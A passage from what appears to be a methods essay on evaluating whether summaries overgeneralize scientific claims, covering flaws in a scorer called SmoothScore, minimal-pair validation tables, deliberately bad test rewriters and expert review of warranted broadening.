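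SmoothScore's instructions are also ambiguous about verbs that express both attribution and doubt. The model has to keep every hedge, but in "One study suggests that the drug works" it could treat "suggests" as a hedge and keep it, or as attribution and drop it. The human check wouldn't reveal such a mistake if the annotators scored the claims after extraction.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their sources, so their coding can't show whether a broader claim is warranted. It counts even a well-supported generalization as an error if the source was narrower, and it doesn't penalize a summary that repeats an unwarranted generic from its source. SmoothScore comes closer to testing whether a claim is warranted, because it compares the claim with every document the report cites. But its judge has to treat those documents as the only evidence, so an agent can score badly for stating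 a well-established fact if it cites one weak paper for it.

Almost all of this work is in English. Translating the instruments wouldn't be enough to use them in other languages, because languages differ in how they hedge and in what their grammar marks. Mandarin verbs have no past-tense ending, so coders would need to go by something other than tense. In Tariana, coders would have to check the verb endings that show how the speaker knows something.

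### Testing with minimal pairs

A better test would start by checking the instrument, before using it on any model. Researchers could write minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in only one device, and see whether the instrument responds on the right dimension and no other. Take the sentence "The authors reported that the drug probably reduced pain in most of the patients":

| Change | Cases | Time | Strength | Voucher |
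|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most" becomes "all" | Wider | Same | Same | Same |
| "Reduced" becomes "reduces" | Same | Wider | Same | Same |
| Delete "probably" | Same | Same | Stronger | Same |
| Delete "The authors reported that" | Same | Same | Same | The writer |
| "Most" becomes "the majority" | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The last row is a control. Without many pairs like it, nobody can tell a real change from a false alarm. A false-alarm rate of 13% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points with 100 controls and about three with 400. Every change should also appear in reverse to test whether an instrument detects gains and losses equally well, a test the trained scorers would have failed.

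The next step is to test the instrument on deliberately bad rewriters. One adds "may" to every sentence, another deletes every hedge, and a third puts everything in the past tense. None should get a good overall result, but coding by form would give the third a perfect score, and SmoothScore would probably reward the first. As in the proposed training data, half of the source claims should be firm and half tentative. The firm half should include positive statements such as "The scan shows pneumonia", which the clinical benchmark lacks. An unnecessary hedge on one of these should count as an error, much as the Brier score penalizes underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

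Once an instrument passes its reliability checks, researchers can use it on models' summaries. They should report each of the four dimensions on its own, because a single total would hide most of the detail. They should also show increases and decreases side by side and count omitted limitations separately. For the invented summary, they would report that the claim covers more cases and a wider span of time than the original, with the same strength and the same source vouching for it. They would also report two omitted limitations, the safety question and the six weeks.

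Experts would then judge whether each broader claim is warranted. They should see the paper's methods and the other relevant trials, but not whether a person or a model wrote the summary. Several experts should judge each claim independently, since they will sometimes disagree. Suppose a model broadens 40 of 100 claims and the experts consider 25 of those 40 warranted. All 40 are unfaithful to their sources, but only 15 go beyond what the evidence supports. A journal that wants accurate abstracts would care about all 40, while a doctor choosing a treatment would care mainly about the 15 unsupported claims.
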